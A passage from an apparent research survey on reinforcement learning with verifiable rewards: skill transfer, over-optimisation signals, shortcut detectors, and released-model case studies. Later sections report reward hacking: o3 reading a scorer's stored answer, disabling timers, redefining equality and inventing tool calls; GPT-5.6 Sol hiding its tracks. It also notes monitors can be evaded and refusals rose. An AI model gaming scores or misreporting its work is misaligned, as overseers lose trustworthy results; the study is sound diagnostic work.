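bits of information. For the output 1234, this is log₂(10,000 / 10), or about 10 bits. A one-to-one function with four digits requires 13.3 bits. Rejecting one wrong string out of 10,000 provides only about 0.0001 bits. Once a is known, the equation |a − b| = 1 leaves at most two of the ten possible values for b, which provides at least 2.3 bits. A model that enumerates therefore runs out of tokens much sooner as problems grow.

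The theory also explains how a reward for the final answer can favour derivation. The ideal advantage of a token is the change it makes to the model's probability of success. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but averaged over many large groups, its updates point in the same direction as updates based on each token's ideal advantage. Training therefore reinforces steps that make success more likely. When the function is one-to-one, a blind guess almost never succeeds, which widens the gap in success rates between guessing and derivation.

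Pang and Wang tested the theory with two other changes to the training on many-to-one functions. In one run they cut the limit on response length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, and in another they ruled out certain digits in the answers. Both changes increased derivation, as the theory predicts. Neither matched the even mixture's overall accuracy, so the theory predicts which method the model uses better than it predicts how accurate the model is.

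The theory also leaves the original failure partly unexplained. The first copy had already learned to use derivation in 85% of its responses, but the theory describes only which steps training reinforces, not when a model will use them on unfamiliar functions. The first copy may have learned to use derivation only on functions that resembled the training ones. Measurements of its internal state give this idea some support. A simple classifier could partly predict the first copy's method before it wrote any reasoning, but could predict the mixed copy's method only after that copy had analysed the function. However, both models had already processed the function's code in the prompt, so an early choice could still have been based on the function.

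The main results come from one base model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was at the edge of its abilities. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the familiar kind of task after training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 steps, which left little room to study how training changed its method.

### When training removes the habit of changing course

A model may keep using a sound method but lose the habits it needs when its first idea fails. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) reports this in OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, which was trained on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested on mathematics. The model first learned to imitate correct puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek model, then underwent reinforcement learning with GSPO, a method related to GRPO that limits changes in the probability of whole responses instead of individual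 tokens. Neither stage included mathematics problems.

The researchers trained a classifier to sort passages of the model's working into nine types. Two of the types were hypothesising (making a tentative claim to test it) and backtracking (rejecting a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point). Over 20 steps of reinforcement learning, both became 95% to 98% less common on the training puzzles, while puzzle accuracy rose.

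The change carried over to OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult olympiad problems. Hypothesising fell from 2.0 to 0.6 passages per response, and backtracking fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking rose from an average of 3.2 passages to 6.6.

Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once a model usually picks the right approach to a puzzle, considering alternatives rarely changes the outcome, so training makes the model do it less often. On a hard mathematics problem, the first approach is often wrong, and a model that seldom reconsiders will stick with it and fail to solve the problem.

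To counter this, they added a novelty bonus for correct rollouts that the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning. If π₀ is that earlier model, each rollout gets the score

s = average of the 100 largest values of −log π₀(token)

The reward for a correct rollout is then

reward = checker's reward + 0.1 z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which s exceeds the average for correct rollouts on the same problem, limited to between −2 and 2. Wrong rollouts get no bonus. The score uses only the 100 most surprising tokens because responses run to about 25,000 tokens and most of these are predictable. Among correct rollouts, the bonus pushes in the opposite direction to a KL penalty.

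The table shows the results on OlymMATH-Hard.

| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23.0% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% |
| After reinforcement learning with the novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% |

Backtracking returned to its earlier level with the bonus, and hypothesising recovered to about 60% of its earlier level. But the evidence that these recoveries caused the higher score is weak. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary one missed, and missed 9 that the ordinary one solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The model trained with the bonus got 24 of its 512 attempts at those 16 problems right, and only three of the 24 contained the patterns of hypothesising and backtracking that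 the researchers were looking for.

The bonus also lowered some scores. Accuracy on one of the training puzzles, Bridges, was 46.0% with the bonus and 79.5% without it, though two of the other three puzzles improved. On easier olympiad problems, pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus and 73.0% without. Ordinary reinforcement learning had raised pass@32 on the hard problems by six points even though hypothesising and backtracking declined.

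### Gains on weak skills and losses on strong ones

Multi-step problems depend on component skills, and training can improve some of these while damaging others. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems. In one system, the operations combine knitting instructions, and adjacent opposite instructions cancel. They then tested the models on chains of two to five operations.

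If the steps in a chain succeed independently, the probability of completing the chain is the product of the probabilities for its steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step chain 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, that rises to 16.8%. Of the chains that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, they solved 22.6% at least once in eight attempts afterwards. Training on easy problems can therefore help a model solve hard ones on which it has never earned a reward.

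The Llama and Gemma models often got worse at operations they had already mastered, even as they improved greatly on those they had been weak at. Wang, Li and colleagues call this capability erosion. The Qwen models had much smaller losses, which the researchers attribute to more consistent reasoning. They did not test that explanation, and the model families also started with different strengths. The training set included single operations from all four systems, so this erosion differs from the forgetting that occurs when easy problems are left out of training.

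Training can erode a skill because it maximises the average reward. Suppose accuracy on operation A rises from 30% to 80%, while accuracy on operation B falls from 95% to 80%. The average rises from 62.5% to 80%, but the model's success rate on a chain of five B operations falls from 77% to 33%.

Training on a second subject can also reduce a model's accuracy on the first. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model's science accuracy was 12.9 points lower after training on science and then mathematics than after training on science alone.

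### Evidence that training does transfer

Other experiments found broad benefits outside the training tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three.

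The researchers then limited the new conversations to health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward hacking. To check whether the conversations alone caused this, they trained another model on the full mixture of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, so the improvement depended on rewarding the traits.

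Some of the improvement could have come from excessive caution. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But counting only cases where neither model refused, the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

These results show that reinforcement learning can change behaviour well beyond the training domain. They are weaker evidence about reasoning methods such as derivation, because the rewards came from written criteria for good conduct rather than from a program checking an answer. A tendency to be honest may also apply to new situations more easily than a way of solving equations.

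Studies have also found transfer from training with exact checkers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that models that learned to combine functions on one task could then combine skills on another, provided they already had the basic skills for the new task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers and new expression structures but remained unreliable on expressions with most of the operations nested on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

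Gains can also transfer to ordinary mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples, but was 82% after training only to imitate solutions. Pang and Wang saw a similar effect with their string functions. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 35.1% for the starting model, 35.9% after training on many-to-one functions and 39.8% after training on the mixture. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the averages are imprecise.

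### Which training tasks favour transfer

Models are more likely to apply what they learned to longer problems when their training includes problems that combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them, using tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Training on single operations did little to help Qwen3-4B-Instruct with sequences, but training on sequences also maintained or improved its performance on single operations. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

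Accumulating small errors explain part of the difference. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time completes 30 in a row only 55% of the time. Sequences also involve situations that never arise in single operations, such as combining results from two earlier branches of a calculation. In the hardest setting, the models were nearly perfect on single operations, but the accuracy of the model trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the combined tasks grew larger.

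Wang, Li and colleagues found that practice on single steps did improve performance on chains of steps, but their chains had at most five steps, and the models initially performed many of those steps poorly. Those models therefore needed to perform single steps more accurately. In the hardest setting that He and colleagues studied, the steps were already easy, and the difficulty lay in combining them.

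It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve problems with three to five parts only if its earlier fine-tuning had included examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model may never have completed a three-part problem, so it would have earned no reward to learn from. The result conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required combining them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

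Transfer also depends on whether a shortcut can earn the reward. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about what characters in stories believe or want. Training on ExploreToM, a dataset with known shortcuts, raised accuracy on that dataset from 62.0% to 94.3% but lowered it on another, Hi-ToM, from 43.6% to 35.3%. The same training on OpenToM, in which the researchers had found no shortcuts, raised accuracy on two other datasets. The score on ToMATO went up from 67.5% to 70.4%, and the score on ExploreToM, 62.0% before training, reached 71.0%.

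The comparison is imperfect because the two models were given different tests. Hi-ToM and ExploreToM also contain shortcuts, so the small gain on ToMATO is the best evidence of better reasoning. Even so, the result fits Pang and Wang's experiment. The checker for their many-to-one tasks had no flaw, but guessing often succeeded. Adding tasks on which guessing almost always fails made the better method more durable.

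Transfer seems to depend more on whether tasks require the same skill than on whether they look alike. *TRON* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, found that training on one ability transferred better to tasks requiring that ability than to tasks with the same visual format. Transfer also may not work in both directions. *When Domains Interact* found that training on other subjects barely improved performance on puzzles, whereas Maniparambil and colleagues found that puzzle training helped with mathematics.

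More varied training helps in some cases, depending on what is varied. In *Forge* (2026), training on ten kinds of optimisation problem instead of three raised the average score on outside tests only from 53.0 to 53.6, though with less data for each kind. Varying the methods a model sees before reinforcement learning had a larger effect. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared two copies of OLMo3-7B, one that had imitated varied solutions and one that had imitated similar ones. Both then had the same GRPO training. On kinds of problem missing from the imitation stage, the copy that had seen varied solutions led by 16.9 points at pass@8. Pang and Wang's extra many-to-one functions added new problems but did not make guessing less useful, which may be why they failed where the one-to-one functions succeeded.

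## What to measure during training

The training reward keeps rising during over-optimisation, so it cannot reveal the problem. Other measurements can reveal it in time to stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint, but each misses some failures or raises false alarms.

### Training reward and held-out success

The simplest check is to test the model regularly on problems outside the training set. If training success climbs while held-out success stays flat, as Chen and colleagues saw with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training has stopped helping on new problems. Small differences in held-out accuracy may be noise, though, because with 500 problems, one attempt at each and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

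Held-out problems do not help detect over-optimisation if the same flawed checker grades them. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base without an answer key, rewarding each rollout whose answer matched the most common answer among the attempts at that problem. They also recorded how often this reward agreed with the true answer. The reward kept rising while both its agreement with the true answer and the model's accuracy on competition problems fell. In an ordinary RLVR run, a developer can make a similar check by regrading a sample of accepted rollouts with a stricter checker, such as the renaming test for the train puzzles.

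Training code already computes the spread of rewards within each group, so tracking it takes no extra computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's handbook, recommends watching it because groups with identical rewards produce no update, whatever the mean reward. The spread and the mean are most useful together. For example, at a mean reward of 50%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures if the model solves every problem half the time, but none do if it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

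### Pass@1 beside pass@k

A fall in pass@k while pass@1 holds steady or rises is the most direct sign of lost coverage. To estimate pass@k for one problem, a developer samples n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. One success in 256 attempts gives a pass@64 of 25%.

The main drawback of pass@k is the compute it takes. Sampling 64 attempts at 500 problems takes 32,000 rollouts, about as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used in 62 steps, so most developers could do this only at a few checkpoints. Pass@k also magnifies errors in the checker. If the checker has a 1% chance of accepting each wrong rollout, a problem that the model cannot solve will look solved in 47% of tests with 64 attempts. The average shows only the net change, so it helps to record which problems the model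 started solving and which it stopped solving.

### What drives entropy down

*What Broke & Why* calls policy entropy the most predictive signal on a training dashboard. Its rule of thumb is that a steady fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05 means collapse is near. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues tested what entropy indicates. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K with GRPO and no KL penalty, varied the settings, and sampled 64 responses to each benchmark problem.

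Three settings had a clear effect on entropy. Raising only GRPO's upper clipping limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, left entropy at 0.54 at the end of training instead of 0.02, because the probabilities of unlikely tokens in successful rollouts could increase more. Increasing the number of updates on each batch of rollouts from one to four cut the final entropy from 0.12 to 0.02. Using less varied training problems also lowered it. A run on 616 similar problems ended at 0.02, compared with 0.12 for a run on the full set of about 17,000.

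Jin and colleagues then separated the effects of rewarded and penalised tokens. Entropy collapsed most severely when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and stayed high when they used only zero or negative ones. Sampled tokens are mostly ones the model already favours, so rewarding them concentrates the distribution and penalising them spreads it out. (In the divisor example most of the fall came from wrong rollouts, but only because the wrong answer had itself become unlikely.)

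The table gives average results on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy on one attempt | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| GRPO, no negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
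| GRPO, no positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The scores come from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025 and the entropy values from the end of training, so the two do not always describe the same model. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem on either changes the average pass@64 by 0.67 points.

### Why entropy alone is a poor guide

Low entropy does not prove that a run has gone wrong. The GRPO run with four updates per batch ended with entropy far below the handbook's threshold of 0.05, yet its single-attempt accuracy was slightly higher than that of the run with one update. Of the 19 trained models that Jin and colleagues compared, the second most accurate (45.5%) had a final entropy of 0.017.

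Coverage on MATH-500, measured by pass@64, was 96.8% with one update per batch but 90.8% with four, which is below the starting model's 95.6%. The extra updates also raised training reward much more than test accuracy. The low-entropy run would look fine to a developer who needs only one good answer, but not to one who plans to sample many answers and pick the best.

Entropy can also be low when a model is getting worse overall. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model that had 5.8 epochs of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. As its entropy collapsed, pass@10 fell from 52.7% to 17.6% between steps 50 and 200, and pass@1 fell from 8.5% to 2.0%. From the entropy curve alone, a reader could not tell this run from one in which the model was becoming more reliable.

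Accuracy gains also don't require a loss of entropy. When Jin and colleagues added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level, accuracy still rose, reaching 34.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 31.4% for GRPO with four updates. Cui and colleagues fitted their curve relating entropy to performance using runs without such entropy control.

High entropy doesn't prove that a model is exploring usefully either. The run without positive advantages had the highest entropy in the table and one of the lowest accuracies. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, reward collapsed in runs with Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B just as entropy rose sharply. Blocking the updates expected to raise entropy kept the runs stable, but the collapse came sooner when updates expected to lower it were also blocked. The rise in entropy therefore probably helped cause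 the collapse. However, the researchers deliberately chose settings prone to collapse, so their runs do not show how often it happens.

Entropy is a better guide to how varied the wording is. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, it had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with a measure of how rarely the responses repeated word sequences. But two responses can use different words for the same method. The correlation between entropy and accuracy also varied by task, from −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, to +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format and content.

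### KL divergence and response length

KL divergence is more informative when compared with the accompanying gain in reward. Suppose KL rises by 0.02 while reward rises by 10 percentage points, and then KL rises by another 0.06 while reward rises by only 2 points. The increase in KL per point of reward has gone from 0.002 to 0.03, so most of the later change in behaviour adds little reward.

The ratio has two weaknesses. It must rise as the reward nears its maximum, even in a healthy run. It can also stay low while a model exploits the checker, because an exploit may require changing only a few tokens.

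A sudden change in response length is easy to spot and is sometimes an early sign of over-optimisation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* recommends monitoring length because responses in the geometry run shortened before accuracy fell. Length can move in either direction. He et al. found that rewarding a model for the probability of its own text led to very short responses, while rewarding low entropy often led to padding with repeated tokens. This padding lowers average entropy without making the model more certain of its reasoning. Shorter responses can be a good sign if accuracy holds, so a change in length is mainly a reason to read some rollouts.

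### Tasks outside the training set

Tests on unrelated tasks can reveal forgetting, but they may miss it if they measure only single-attempt accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, using GRPO with one update per batch. Its single-attempt accuracy on IF-Eval rose from 22.7% to 30.2%, while its pass@64 fell from 80.5% to 72.9%. A developer who measured only single-attempt accuracy would have concluded that the training had improved instruction following.

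A useful set of outside tests includes tasks the model already did well before training, since those are the skills it can lose. It also includes harder versions of the training tasks, like those that showed a difference between Pang and Wang's two models.

### How early the model settles on an answer

A model that takes a shortcut can still write long and plausible reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed TRACE, a test that measures how much of its reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward. They cut off the reasoning at several points, force the model to answer at each one, and average the reward over several sampled answers. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

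For example, a model that works out the number of divisors of 360 might earn an average reward of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of its reasoning. A model that has copied the answer from the prompt might earn 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. Averaging the four values gives a rough score of 0.4 for the first model and 0.95 for the second.

To test TRACE, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The score rose sharply when the model started using the number, but stayed flat for a model trained without it. KL divergence and response length changed similarly for both models, so neither measure would have exposed the shortcut. In another experiment, the checker accepted any negative number, and models learned to reason normally and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. TRACE could detect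 this because the models' answers were already negative when they were forced to answer early.

A newer method, ConfLens, measures confidence instead of reward. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each step and examine the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. If the probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, the model has probably settled on an answer. The score is the area under the curve of confidence across the reasoning steps, and computing it requires no answer key, checker or repeated sampling.

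Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train models to take shortcuts, with two kinds of loophole. In one, the prompt contained the answer, presented as the question's number in mathematics and placed at the start of the prompt in code tasks. In the other, a flawed checker accepted any multiple of 5 in mathematics, or any answer containing a "2" in code. They trained each model until it earned more reward than one trained without the loophole. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed with the loophole in place but failed without it.

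One trained model learned to rely so heavily on hints that it invented one. When asked how many pupils took only mathematics, it correctly worked out 39, then switched to 28 because that seemed "the closest and most fitting answer".

The table compares the detectors' F1 scores on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that were shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the detector flagged. A perfect score is 1. If half the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would score 0.67.

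| Task and loophole | GPT-4o reading the reasoning | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer in prompt | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, flawed checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, answer in prompt | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, flawed checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

The two methods were about equally good in mathematics, and ConfLens did better on code. ConfLens also took 0.35 seconds per mathematics query, compared with 3.82 for TRACE. Asking the models to state their confidence worked badly. In both mathematics settings with trained shortcuts, their answers separated shortcuts from honest reasoning slightly worse than chance.

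These scores are probably better than a developer would get in a real run. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold for each detector using labelled examples, which nobody has for an unknown shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues instead use the starting model's average score as the threshold, but this misses some shortcuts that the starting model already takes. Both detectors were also weaker when a model had only begun to use a shortcut, which is when a warning would be most useful.

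A model can commit to an answer early without exploiting a loophole. It may reach the answer to an easy problem at once and keep writing, and training can make this overthinking more common. Comparing TRACE scores on problems known to have no loophole, before and after training, would show how much of a rise comes from overthinking. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hide the shortcut until the end of their reasoning, though they did not test this.

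### Changes in the weights

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of trouble in the weights. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect line. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 in 12 RLVR runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 0.43 in one supervised fine-tuning run.

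Near entropy collapse, the weights stopped following straight lines. This change could serve as a warning if it happens before the collapse, but the researchers could not tell which came first. A good linear fit also does not show that training is going well. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on the 2024 AIME dropped from 42% to 32%, yet the median R² was still 0.84.

### Reading a training log

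The invented log below describes a model trained on mathematics problems and tested on 500 held-out ones. The training checker wrongly accepts any answer box that contains the correct number, even if it also contains other numbers. The stricter checker accepts only the correct number on its own.

| Measurement (invented) | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 40% | 55% | 65% | 85% |
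| Held-out pass@1, training checker | 38% | 50% | 51% | 74% |
| Held-out pass@1, stricter checker | 38% | 50% | 51% | 41% |
| Held-out pass@64, stricter checker | 80% | 81% | 72% | 64% |
| Policy entropy | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| KL added per point of reward | – | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Mean response length (tokens) | 900 | 820 | 800 | 780 |
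| Accuracy on unrelated tasks | 60% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| TRACE score of rewarded rollouts | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Up to step 100, the model shows healthy sharpening. Held-out pass@1 rises by 12 points under both checkers, and coverage stays steady. Entropy falls more in this period than in the rest of the run, so an alarm based on the size of the fall would go off while training was still healthy.

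By step 300, the model has lost coverage. Training reward has risen another 10 points, but held-out pass@1 has barely moved and pass@64 has fallen 9 points, or 45 problems. A record of individual problems might show 55 lost and 10 gained. The checkers still agree, so the flaw in the training checker did not cause the loss. Each point of reward now takes three times as much KL as before.

By step 500, the model is exploiting the checker. The held-out score is up 23 points under the training checker, the largest gain of the run, but down 10 points under the stricter one. Anyone reading a few accepted answers would find boxes containing lists such as "12, 18, 24, 30". The TRACE score has doubled, because a list of likely numbers can earn the reward before the model has done much reasoning. Entropy, response length and scores on the unrelated tasks show no sign of this, and KL per point of reward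 looks better than at any earlier checkpoint.

The developer should fix the checker and resume from step 100. The model at step 300 is just as accurate on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve some problems, and further training may not restore it.

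## Signs in released models

Companies publish little about the problems and rewards they use to train their released models, so users and outside evaluators who see odd behaviour usually have to guess what caused it. Developers can check their own training records, and in one case OpenAI traced a strange habit to a particular reward and published the figures.

### OpenAI's o3: strong results and invented facts

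In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web, run code and use other tools while it reasoned. According to OpenAI's system card, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found o3 more capable than other public models. METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that o3 gave him a direct link when he asked for an animation of the boat circling in CoastRunners, which had once taken him at least 15 minutes to find.

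OpenAI's o3 often reasoned in strange English. The company later published extracts from a checkpoint saved during o3's training, including the sentence "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

o3 also got more facts wrong than its predecessor, o1. OpenAI measured this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks about people.

| Test | Result | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
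| PersonQA | Correct | 47% | 59% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16% | 33% |
| SimpleQA | Correct | 47% | 49% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44% | 51% |

OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones, but said the cause needed more research. If the rates of correct and false answers are both shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92% of PersonQA and o1 only 63%. Of the extra 29 points, 12 were correct answers and 17 were false. o3 may therefore have learned at least as many facts as o1 but guessed where o1 would have declined to answer.

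Some of the information o3 made up concerned its own work. Lambert cites tests by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in which o3 tried to solve tasks and described actions it had not taken. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects complaints from users. One user, Peter Wildeford, found o3 smarter than any other model he had used but complained that it tried to slip made-up information into his email drafts. Such reports show that the problem occurred in ordinary use, but not how often.

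### How o3 gamed scored tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides the best measurements of o3's reward hacking. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already computed. o3's program searched the scorer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison with its output returned true.

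METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. These figures come from an earlier version of o3, though METR saw similar results with the released version.

Several things could explain the difference between the two sets. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made flaws easier to find and may have led the model to exploit them. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

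The true rates may be higher. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and used another model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST, then read the flagged runs by hand. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed cases that the other caught.

Misunderstanding of the task is a poor explanation for the behaviour. After o3 planned the trick with the stored answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR added various instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to game the score in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences.

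### What may have caused o3's faults

o3 earned no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR infers that it had learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried the habit over to similar tasks. One detail supports this. In a task based on programming contests, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from a file, although METR had not supplied any answers. A model that had found answers this way in training might keep looking for them. The controlled runs on train puzzles showed that a weak checker can teach a 7-billion-parameter model a shortcut, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that test on o3.

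Lambert's explanation also covers the invented actions. OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools, but the rest of the explanation is conjecture. Lambert suggests that the training may have rewarded successful tool calls, and that the checker sometimes counted a fake call as real. After a few such rewards, the model would keep inventing calls. He also guesses that OpenAI used language models as judges on a large scale, alongside exact checks of mathematics and code. A judge that reads only the final response could easily accept a false account of how the model produced that response.

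Other explanations are possible. People often describe the steps they took when they write a report, so a model trained on human writing might add such a description by imitation. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else would also encourage guessing, because "I don't know" always scores 0. That would fit the PersonQA figures, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it rewarded answers to factual questions.

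OpenAI could test Lambert's first guess by searching its training records for rewarded rollouts that describe tool calls that never ran. If it found many, a simple fix in principle would be to check in the reward whether each action took place, which Lambert notes the system running the tools can always confirm.

### The same faults in 2026

Reward hacking persisted in later models. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks.

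The cheating also made it hard to measure what Sol could do. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

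A higher rate of detected cheating does not prove that Sol's training rewarded cheating more often than o3's did. A more capable model can find more flaws in a test, and METR may have become better at detecting cheating.

The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared to behave better than Sol. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. These flags cover more than gaming a score, so the result is not directly comparable with METR's. A model can also receive fewer flags because it hides its misbehaviour better. METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

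OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026. Six days later, it added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the weaknesses of its monitoring and signs that the model could recognise an evaluation.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has fixed the invented facts. The Astra card includes a hallucination test, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. The result therefore cannot be compared with o3's 33% on PersonQA. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick gives his impression of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as an experienced user with early access. He finds it still uneven, but no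 longer mainly because of simple errors or hallucinations.

### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The creatures appeared mostly in metaphors. No evaluation score had dropped and no training measurement had jumped, so OpenAI learned of the habit from people who noticed it. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced a larger one. OpenAI had access to the training data, so it could look for the cause directly.

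OpenAI then found that the word "goblin" was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Nerdy's instructions called for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

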